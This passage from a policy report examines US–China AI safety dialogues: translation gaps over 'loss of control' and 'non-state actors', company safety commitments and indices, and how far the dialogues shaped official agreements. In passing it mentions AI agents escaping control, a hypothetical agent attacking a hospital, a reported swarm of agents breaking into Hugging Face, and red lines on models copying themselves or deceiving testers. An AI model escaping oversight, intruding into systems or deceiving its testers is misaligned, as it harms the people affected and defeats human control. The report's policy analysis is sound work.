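Li's entry also quotes a Chinese government-backed framework that applies *shikong* to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger is that terrorists learn from a model how to make them. English-speaking specialists would call this misuse or proliferation, because the model may be doing what its user asks. A Chinese promise to prevent *shikong* could therefore include filtering weapons knowledge out of models, which an American might not expect.

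Li also borrows two tests from international law for when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. "Overall control" requires the state to finance, train or equip the group and also to help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires the state to give direct orders for the particular acts. Under these tests, a commander who plans a drone swarm's mission but leaves each strike to the software would have overall control but not effective control. Two countries could both promise "human control" of such weapons but choose different tests.

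"Loss of control" is not much clearer in English. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even writers who discuss it at length seldom define control. They base their own definition on setting and achieving goals. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that existing definitions vary widely in scope and timescale. Even with a good Chinese equivalent, a translator still has to ask which meaning the English speaker intended.

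### Alignment, and inherent and secondary risks

Li's entry uses *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), "value alignment", for "alignment". But where he describes an AI agent whose programmed objective does not match what people wanted, the Chinese text uses *shipei* (失配), an engineering term for a mismatch, and the English version uses "misalignment". Searching Chinese documents only for *duiqi* would miss this passage on the problem that most worries Western alignment researchers.

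The meaning of "value alignment" also depends on whose values are used. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A company could improve its model's value alignment in that sense by making it refuse political questions, without making it any less likely to deceive its operators.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly of *shikong* in AI and distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The second adjective, *yansheng*, means "derived", so "secondary" is slightly misleading if read as "less important". The pair resembles the classification in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the framework sorts risks into layers and matches them with technical countermeasures. The layers are flaws in the technology itself, dangers in its applications, and wider effects derived from those applications.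 A model's tendency to invent facts is an inherent risk. If people come to trust the model and stop checking its answers, the resulting decline in their judgement is a derived risk.

Specialists read Xi's phrase differently. Arcesati thinks it could reflect worry about flaws in model design and unpredictable behaviour, but she does not think the speech shows that China's leaders share the international concern about alignment. She points to an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal, which seemed to favour a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, puts more weight on the phrase's position in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and Lu links its new prominence to Chinese models approaching the frontier. The wording alone does not settle what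 Xi meant, and Arcesati suggests watching whether China now speeds up technical safety research or only tightens control over the industry.

### The two texts of the London statement

Tsinghua AIR prints the English original of the 2026 IDAIS statement below its official Chinese translation, so readers can compare them. Most of the translation is close. The table lists the main differences, with the Chinese translated back into English.

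| English original | Chinese version | Could it matter in an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| "trillions of dollars" | hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if the figure set a threshold |
| "millions of lives" | tens of millions of lives | Only if the figure set a threshold |
| Some damage is "now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid | No, this is a forecast |
| AI-enabled cyberattacks are "already upon us" | They are close at hand | Perhaps, if a duty began with the first attack |
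| "domestic capacity" to test models | *zizhu* (自主), or self-reliant, capacity | Yes, if it discouraged the use of foreign tests |
| "loss of control over" AI systems | the *shikong* of AI systems | Yes, if nobody defined it |
| Non-state actors have "intent and capacity" to misuse AI | Non-state actors lack government authorisation | Yes |

The figures are almost certainly slips. Chinese groups large numbers by the *wan* (万), ten thousand, and the *yi* (亿), a hundred million. A trillion is a *wan* of *yi*, but the Chinese text has thousands of *yi*, which makes hundreds of billions. For "millions" the translator needed hundreds of *wan*, but the text has thousands, which makes tens of millions. Each mistake is a single wrong character that changes the figure by a factor of ten. One figure is too low and the other too high, so the translator was probably not trying to exaggerate or play down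 the danger. The slips do little harm in a closing appeal, but the same kind of slip in a rule on which incidents a country must report would change the reporting threshold tenfold.

*Zizhu* is a fair translation of "domestic", but in Chinese technology policy it often suggests independence from foreign suppliers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models with British software, and an official who wanted to end that practice could cite the Chinese text but not the English.

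The English and Chinese footnotes define non-state actors differently. The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the "intent and capacity" to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote refers to groups or individuals without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology and money. The definitions differ too much for this to be a small writing error, and the Chinese one may come from an earlier draft.

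Both definitions cover a gang that uses a model to extort money from hospitals. They come apart in other cases:

- **Private hackers working for a ministry.** The English can include them because they are outside government and mean to do harm. The Chinese leaves them out because a government authorised them.
- **An angry amateur with no skills.** The Chinese includes this person at once, but the English does so only when the person becomes capable of misusing AI.
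- **A company whose AI agent escapes during a test and attacks a hospital.** The English leaves the company out because it intended no misuse. The Chinese could include it, since no government authorised the attack.

The difference in wording matters most for hired hackers. If two governments agreed to help each other stop non-state attackers, the Chinese wording would exempt contractors on an official mission, but a government could claim the exemption only by admitting that it had sent them. Under the English wording, a government might have to help investigate its own contractors.

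Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also define "non-state actor" differently. In the CISS collection, Li uses it in the broadest sense, to include companies, universities and loose alliances of hackers as well as terrorists. Kyle Chan, an American participant, writes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* about individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and "other malicious groups". OpenAI and Alibaba are therefore non-state actors only by Li's definition. In the same Brookings collection, Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, doubts that a simple division between state and non-state works, because companies and individual developers often stand between government regulation and private use.

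### What nuclear negotiators learned

Nuclear negotiators had similar trouble with Russian. *Kontrol* usually means checking or inspection rather than command, so a literal translation of "arms control" can suggest inspecting weapons, when an American may mean limiting them. The confusion was sensitive because Soviet officials already suspected that American inspectors wanted to spy.

American and Chinese nuclear scientists dealt with the problem more systematically. In April 2006, after almost 20 years of meetings, their groups considered writing a joint glossary. The American group was CISAC, the National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee. Its partner was the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which was part of a peace association rather than China's academy. Several members of the Chinese glossary team worked at the institute that designs China's nuclear weapons. The two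 groups produced the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which has about 1,000 terms.

The Chinese scientists drew up the first list of terms for the nuclear glossary. The two teams then worked by email and at joint meetings, and outside experts in both countries reviewed the text. For most terms, the teams readily agreed on a translation and printed only the pair. Where a word had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, they wrote a common definition. Where a term had several meanings within one language, they listed the meanings a reader might meet, for example among soldiers or diplomats. They took definitions from international documents where possible, then from government documents, then from reference works. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) gives "deterrence" and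 "active defense" as examples of terms that needed care.

The book's Chinese title uses *he anquan* for "nuclear security". In Chinese, the International Atomic Energy Agency now distinguishes nuclear safety, *he anquan*, from nuclear security, *he anbao* (核安保). AI specialists have no equally settled pair of Chinese terms.

The National Academies credit the project with leading to an official glossary that the five recognised nuclear powers presented in 2015. This is the organisers' own account, but officials can adopt a list of definitions without accepting anyone's policy.

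### How the AI glossaries came about

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams instead publish parallel, unofficial glossaries, in which each side defines the terms for itself. The American team quotes government publications where it can, while the Chinese team relies on military reference works, national standards and official papers.

Dong Ting of CISS joined the terminology group in September 2023. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), she recalls that everyone wanted to manage the risks of AI but kept having to ask what those risks were. Some turned out to be familiar cyber dangers that AI had made worse. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed 20 risk terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025 and each defined nine of them. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered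 AI use* (Xu, 2025) quotes Dong as saying at a Brookings panel in January 2025 that the aim was also to understand "why we define things differently".

In an article on the greatest risk from AI, Dong argues that each power prefers words that suit it. American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. European talk of "trustworthy AI" builds on Europe's experience as a regulator. China favours the phrase "AI safety is a global public good".

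Some military terms have no exact counterpart in Chinese. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts offer "command relationship" as the nearest equivalent of "chain of command". They also explain that "meaningful human control" is an academic concept, not an official military term.

The entries on autonomous weapons differ more seriously. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. The Chinese experts quote their government's description of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have at least five features: they are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human prediction. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but can be recalled is autonomous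 by the American definition but acceptable by the Chinese one, so a ban limited to "unacceptable" weapons would not cover it.

### When vague wording helps

Vague wording can still help two sides endorse a principle that neither has to apply immediately. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they did not say how far a leader could rely on an AI system's advice before the decision stopped being human. Insisting on a definition might have prevented the agreement, since their experts had not agreed on what "meaningful human control" meant either.

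The same vagueness becomes dangerous when a government has to act on the words. If one side thinks the other has promised to stop its contractors, and the other thinks it promised only to stop criminals, the first serious attack will look like a broken promise. Negotiators could find such gaps before signing by giving both delegations the same ten hypothetical incidents and asking each, separately and in its own language, which ones the agreement covers.

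## Safety contacts and commitments between Western and Chinese AI companies

Even a carefully worded agreement between governments would depend on the companies that build frontier models, because they hold the models, see the test results first and can delay a release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed the release of its new model, GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

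Western and Chinese companies have had little direct contact about safety. Mostly they have made similar promises separately.

### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts privately in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, which mediates in conflict regions, convened the meetings, and officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about them, according to the technology newsletter Ben's Bites. The Financial Times made the meetings public in January 2024.

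The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore covered that report under a misleading title, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part, according to DailyAI. The meetings therefore connected Western companies with Chinese academics, who could not make commitments on behalf of Chinese developers.

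Firstpost (2024) reported that the participants discussed the possible spread of misinformation and how to develop more advanced AI safely. They published no joint statement. It is unclear what, if anything, they agreed on, or whether the talks changed how any company tests or releases its models.

### Two sets of promises

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) says their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. The Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025).

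Chinese companies also made promises at home. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which China's industry ministry guides, published safety commitments signed by 17 companies. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, and all three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul text. In July 2025 CAICT, the ministry's think tank, led a revision of the commitments and presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

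The table compares the Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) and the revision published by Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Companies define when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how they chose that level | Companies set "realistic" risk baselines | Unchanged |
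| Testing | Staff and outsiders test for severe and novel threats | Specialists test models before each release or update, including for uses such as healthcare and finance | Unchanged |
| Transparency | Companies publish a safety framework and give trusted bodies, including their governments, details they cannot publish | Companies disclose their safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Unchanged |
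| Promise to stop | Companies do not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | None | None |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Companies take appropriate safety measures | Unchanged |
| Frontier risks | Severe risks are the main subject | Companies study risks including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents | Companies guard against misuse in high-risk settings, with no mention of uncontrollable elements |
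| Sharing across borders | Companies work towards sharing information, with no mention of borders | None | Companies share experience of finding and reducing risks |

The thresholds differ more than their similar wording suggests. A company that signed in Seoul has to decide in advance what would make a model too dangerous. The Chinese phrase translated as "realistic" means that a baseline should suit practical needs, so a company could comply by setting a maximum error rate for medical answers without ever considering biological weapons.

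The Seoul promise to stop is also weaker than it looks, because each company chooses its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Singer suggests that China avoided red lines because they could look too restrictive while the government was trying to encourage AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

State backing could still make the Chinese promises harder to abandon than voluntary Western ones, which companies can usually withdraw without anyone's permission. According to Singer, the alliance's working groups wrote a voluntary pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020, and these later became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

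Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, and hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text too. China launched its own AI governance initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, so a domestic version can be a first step toward signing an international one. But the Seoul text had 20 signatories in December 2025, the same number as in February.

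The July 2025 revision put more emphasis on misuse and less on loss of control. CAICT said it would promote compliance through public disclosure and testing. In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and 28 other companies signed a pact on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

### Whether companies kept their promises

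The easiest Seoul promise to check is to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, all of which had signed in Seoul or joined later. The eight signatories not on the list are the three Chinese companies, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi.

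A published safety framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks and found a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 54 per cent.

The most recent comparison that includes Chinese companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The highest possible score is 4.3 (A+).

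| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI (US) | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta (US) | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI (US) | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
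| DeepSeek (China) | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

The Chinese companies scored lower than the leading American ones, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than their own leadership on safety. It criticises their "complete passivity" in leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance.

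The scores may understate what Chinese companies do. The experts relied mainly on public documents, so they could miss anything a company reported privately to a regulator. They received a summary of Chinese regulations to help with this. The index's list of voluntary commitments includes the Seoul text and a European code but not the Chinese alliance's text, which all three Chinese companies signed. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so its standards are demanding. Z.ai answered its survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

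Western companies also leave gaps in their documentation. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed accounts of how their models should behave. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit their own reports to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), but neither did Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

Of their safety commitments, AI companies have retreated most from the promise to pause near a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their earlier pause commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

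Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, each would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies would therefore need reliable information about their foreign rivals, which they currently have few ways to get.

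Z.ai's delay in releasing model weights in August came too late to be counted in the index. The delay was modest, but the Chinese commitments did not require it, so it is better evidence of caution than signing them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai planned to release the weights after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. In October, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Kimi, the model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, had new limits on offensive hacking.

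### What limits direct contact

**Export controls.** In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on its Entity List, so American companies that talk to it face the same legal uncertainty as universities that deal with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. China introduced AI export controls in 2026. Concordia AI did not think these controls would end open-weight releases, but they may make Chinese engineers more careful about what they discuss abroad.

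A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models in "industrial-scale campaigns", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The risk of distillation makes some safety work harder to share, because a long record of a model's responses to testers can also be used to train another model.

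In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated, partly because of distillation. Such bans make it difficult for Chinese developers to check an American company's safety claims, whereas Americans can freely test Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's testing centre had finished assessing it by 8 July, according to CAISI (2026).

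Competition law in both countries restricts agreements between competitors. If two companies agreed to delay their next models, a regulator could treat this as a cartel limiting supply, even if they did it for safety. Sharing release dates or development plans could cause similar trouble. Exchanging information about a security flaw carries less legal risk because it need not reveal anything about prices or products.

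American officials now influence when companies release their models. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request and released it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A company in that position has good reason not to share test results with a Chinese rival. American officials have also accused Alibaba and Z.ai of military ties, which both deny. In August the White House was drafting plans to make other countries side with either the US or China on AI, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

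Because of these barriers, company staff mostly meet through larger groups. Employees of American and Chinese developers contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. People from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax worked with Western academics on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*.

### Proposals for narrow exchange

American companies already have an agreement that could serve as a template. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about flaws that could make a model unsafe, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the forum said members had shared such information, but did not identify the companies or incidents involved.

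American and Chinese companies could start with the first two, which reveal less about unreleased models.

**Vulnerability notices.** If an American company's model finds a serious flaw in free software that hospitals in both countries use, the company could tell the software's maintainers first, then alert Chinese developers when a repair is ready. A government that learns of the flaw could exploit it before hospitals fix it. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days, and American intelligence agencies also collect flaws. Waiting for the repair reduces this risk, but leaves hospitals unwarned if criminals have already found the flaw.

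**Incident notices.** A company that lost control of an AI agent could tell foreign companies how to recognise and block it. The recipients could check the warning against their own network records without seeing the model or its answers, so the notice would be of little use for distilling the model. The company might still keep quiet to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment. A legal duty to report serious incidents at home would reduce that temptation, because the company would have to tell its own government anyway.

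When Z.ai announced a two-week delay to its model's release, it could also have offered foreign software maintainers early access so they could look for flaws. The delay was already public, so the offer would not have revealed a secret launch date. Z.ai would still have had to choose maintainers it trusted not to pass on the model.

According to Concordia AI, Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar who insists on reciprocity, would have the two sides share methods for evaluating models, attacking them in tests and detecting deepfakes. These methods are harder to exchange usefully. A CAICT report described by Concordia AI found that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values.

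Cai's demand for reciprocity applies to the simpler notices too. Companies from both countries would have to write the form together, because inviting Chinese developers to adopt the forum's form would not be reciprocal.

The Carnegie Endowment advises the US government to draw on developers' expertise when it talks to China, while keeping their commercial interests in mind. For instance, a company might propose a reporting threshold just above its own latest incident. Independent security specialists could draft the thresholds, and the companies could then comment on whether their staff could apply them.

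## How far the dialogues have influenced official AI policy

Official US–China talks on AI began in 2024 and have produced few agreements, most of them only a sentence or two long. Several of these agreements resemble earlier proposals from unofficial dialogues, but the resemblance alone does not show that the dialogues led to them.

### What the two governments have agreed

At their summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on chips.

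Hass blamed poor preparation, while Singer blamed the choice of delegates. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize its wider relationship with the United States, as it had seen earlier climate talks.

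Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also called for prudence in developing military AI, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He recalls that Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and that agreeing would mean differing publicly from their partner Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

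The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May that year, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the visit, covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

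Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. The first session took place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Within a week, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up an incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also established a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

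The governments left most of the details open. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define "incident". *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would have to be reported or what should happen after an alert, and that they had not announced a date for the November exchange.

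Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone that picks its own target during a battle already under way would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

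### How to trace influence

Almost all the government papers on the AI dialogues are still secret, so researchers have to rely on weaker evidence than historians of Pugwash have, who can compare minutes with Soviet party files.

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check. For an idea from the unofficial talks to have influenced policy, it must have come up there before officials adopted it, but many ideas that meet this condition had no influence.

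Matching language in dialogue statements and official policy helps show influence only if the wording is unusual. Officials and scientists could each write "human control" without having read the other's work. A shared list of five unusual items, or a shared mistake, would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

The dialogues may have influenced policy through people who took part in both the dialogues and government policymaking. A participant who later joins a government can bring ideas from the dialogue with them, but a retired official who joins a dialogue may be bringing the government's ideas to it.

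The best evidence of influence is documents and testimony, particularly from officials who had no stake in the dialogue. Sarah Beran, a former White House official, gave such testimony about the use of Track II to restart military talks, but her account does not show that an idea about AI passed from a dialogue into policy.

The last test is whether officials would have adopted the policy without the dialogues. Researchers can look for an official statement of the idea that predates them, or for an event that would have pushed officials towards it on its own.

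In the table, "strong" would mean that an official or a government document credits the dialogue and no other cause is enough to explain the result. "Moderate" means that the timing fits, someone could have carried the idea from the dialogue to the government, and other causes explain only part of the result. "Weak" means that other causes explain the result well enough. The grades describe only the available evidence, and a dialogue could have had more influence than anyone can now show, because governments value these talks partly for being deniable.

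| Case | Timing | Who could have carried the idea | Main rival explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua and the nuclear statement | Fits | Former officials in both teams | The principle was already US policy | Moderate |
| Beijing red lines and later texts | Fits | Scientists who signed several of the texts | Companies were already setting danger thresholds | Moderate for public appeals, weak for governments |
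| IDAIS London and the focus on non-state actors | Fits | Nobody known on the American side | The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Weak |
| Chinese official language on loss of control | Official warnings came before IDAIS | Scientists who advise the Chinese state | Chinese models were catching up | Weak for IDAIS, moderate for Chinese scientists |

### The nuclear statement

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has the best claim to have influenced an agreement between the American and Chinese presidents. Its teams met 11 times between October 2019 and January 2025. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said at a Brookings event that January that the teams had agreed, among other things, that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and that the presidents had then endorsed this point. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying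 that the dialogue's five years of discussion laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

All of this testimony comes from the dialogue's own side. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traced the progress on nuclear weapons to the glossary that the two teams published in August 2024. But by Sullivan's account officials had been negotiating since 2023, so the statement cannot have originated with the glossary or at the Geneva talks, which Concordia AI credits with producing it.

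Sullivan calls Track II discussions valuable but does not connect them with the nuclear statement. He had a reason to emphasise his own officials' work, just as Brookings had a reason to emphasise its dialogue. Still, he knew how the negotiation had gone, and because he was arguing for more contact with China, he had little reason to hide a Track II success.

The dialogue was hardly necessary on the American side, because the US government had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" on the use of nuclear weapons. Kahl was under secretary of defence for policy at the time and took over the American team later. His role is therefore better evidence that official thinking influenced the dialogue than the reverse.

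It is harder to explain why China agreed despite its suspicions and Russia's objections, but the dialogue could have made a difference. If Chinese experts had discussed the principle for years and found nothing in it that threatened China's forces, they could have told the Foreign Ministry so. The Tsinghua centre was well placed to do this because Fu Ying, its chair when the dialogue began, is a former vice-minister. American officials could also have learned from Kahl's team that the Chinese might accept the principle. But nobody has published a memo or described a briefing that would confirm that either happened. Beijing may simply have wanted to end Biden's term on good terms by making a promise it had no wish to break.

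There is moderate evidence that the dialogue contributed to Chinese acceptance, but weak evidence that it produced the statement. Xiao Qian, who has taken part from the beginning, said in January 2025 that the teams had built understanding among themselves, but that tension between the countries had limited their progress.

The same dialogue might deserve some credit for the incident channel. According to Longterm Wiki, a Brookings article of January 2024 recommended that the official talks cover both human control of nuclear weapons and the sharing of information about AI incidents. In May 2026, Xiao proposed a way to communicate about incidents, four months before Bessent did. But Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between the two proposals. That break-in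 gave officials reason enough to propose an alert system without a think tank's suggestion.

### The Beijing red lines

The IDAIS scientists named their five red lines in March 2024. In February 2025 the founders of China's safety association, including Andrew Yao, took up the idea. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* used the same term in its appeal to governments for binding limits. Its more than 200 signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had also signed IDAIS statements. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites both the Oxford and the Beijing statements from IDAIS.

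A citation shows that the agency's writers knew of the statements, but not that any government changed its policy because of them. The closest official parallel is the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. These came only two months after the Beijing meeting, but the idea was older. Anthropic had published a policy built on danger thresholds in September 2023, a month before the first IDAIS meeting, and the British government did not need the Beijing list to ask other companies for similar policies.

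Bengio offers another route into official bodies as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and presented its first report to governments in July 2026. But he and his co-chair, Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Without making recommendations, the panel can describe how close models are to a danger but cannot ask governments to set a limit there.

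The US government also objects to the kind of institution the scientists wanted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China favours a UN role but has been building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. A common set of red lines would need both governments to support the same body.

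The two presidents endorsed limits on what commanders may hand over to a machine, first for nuclear weapons and later for military operations generally. These limits are not among the five red lines that scientists set out in Beijing, which concern what a machine might be able to do, such as copy itself or deceive its testers. Neither government has promised to stop developing a system because it has one of those abilities.

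### Non-state actors after the London meeting

In the third case, the timing appears to suggest influence. The IDAIS scientists, meeting in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, asked the United States and China to treat the misuse of AI by non-state actors as a common threat. About four weeks later, Bessent named non-state actors as the subject of the new official talks.

However, on 7 April, ten days before the scientists met, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In the CNBC interview quoted by Geopolitechs, Bessent described a sudden jump in the power of American models, beginning with Mythos, and said the two countries would try to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He did not mention the scientists. CICIR, the Chinese state think tank that took part in the cyber dialogue, also cited Mythos when it called for cooperation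 on AI the same week.

Mythos probably led both the scientists and Bessent to choose this subject, so the fact that he spoke after the London meeting is only weak evidence that the meeting influenced officials. Suppose, using invented figures, that after Mythos there was a 90 per cent chance that officials would raise the subject of non-state actors if the meeting had not influenced them, and a 95 per cent chance if it had. Someone who initially put the chance of influence at 50 per cent would raise it to only 51 per cent after hearing Bessent.

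In January 2026, three months before both events, Sullivan had already listed attacks by terrorists using AI among the dangers that China and the United States share. American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had also been writing about non-state actors, so if unofficial talks did help to prepare officials, IDAIS was not the only dialogue that could have done so.

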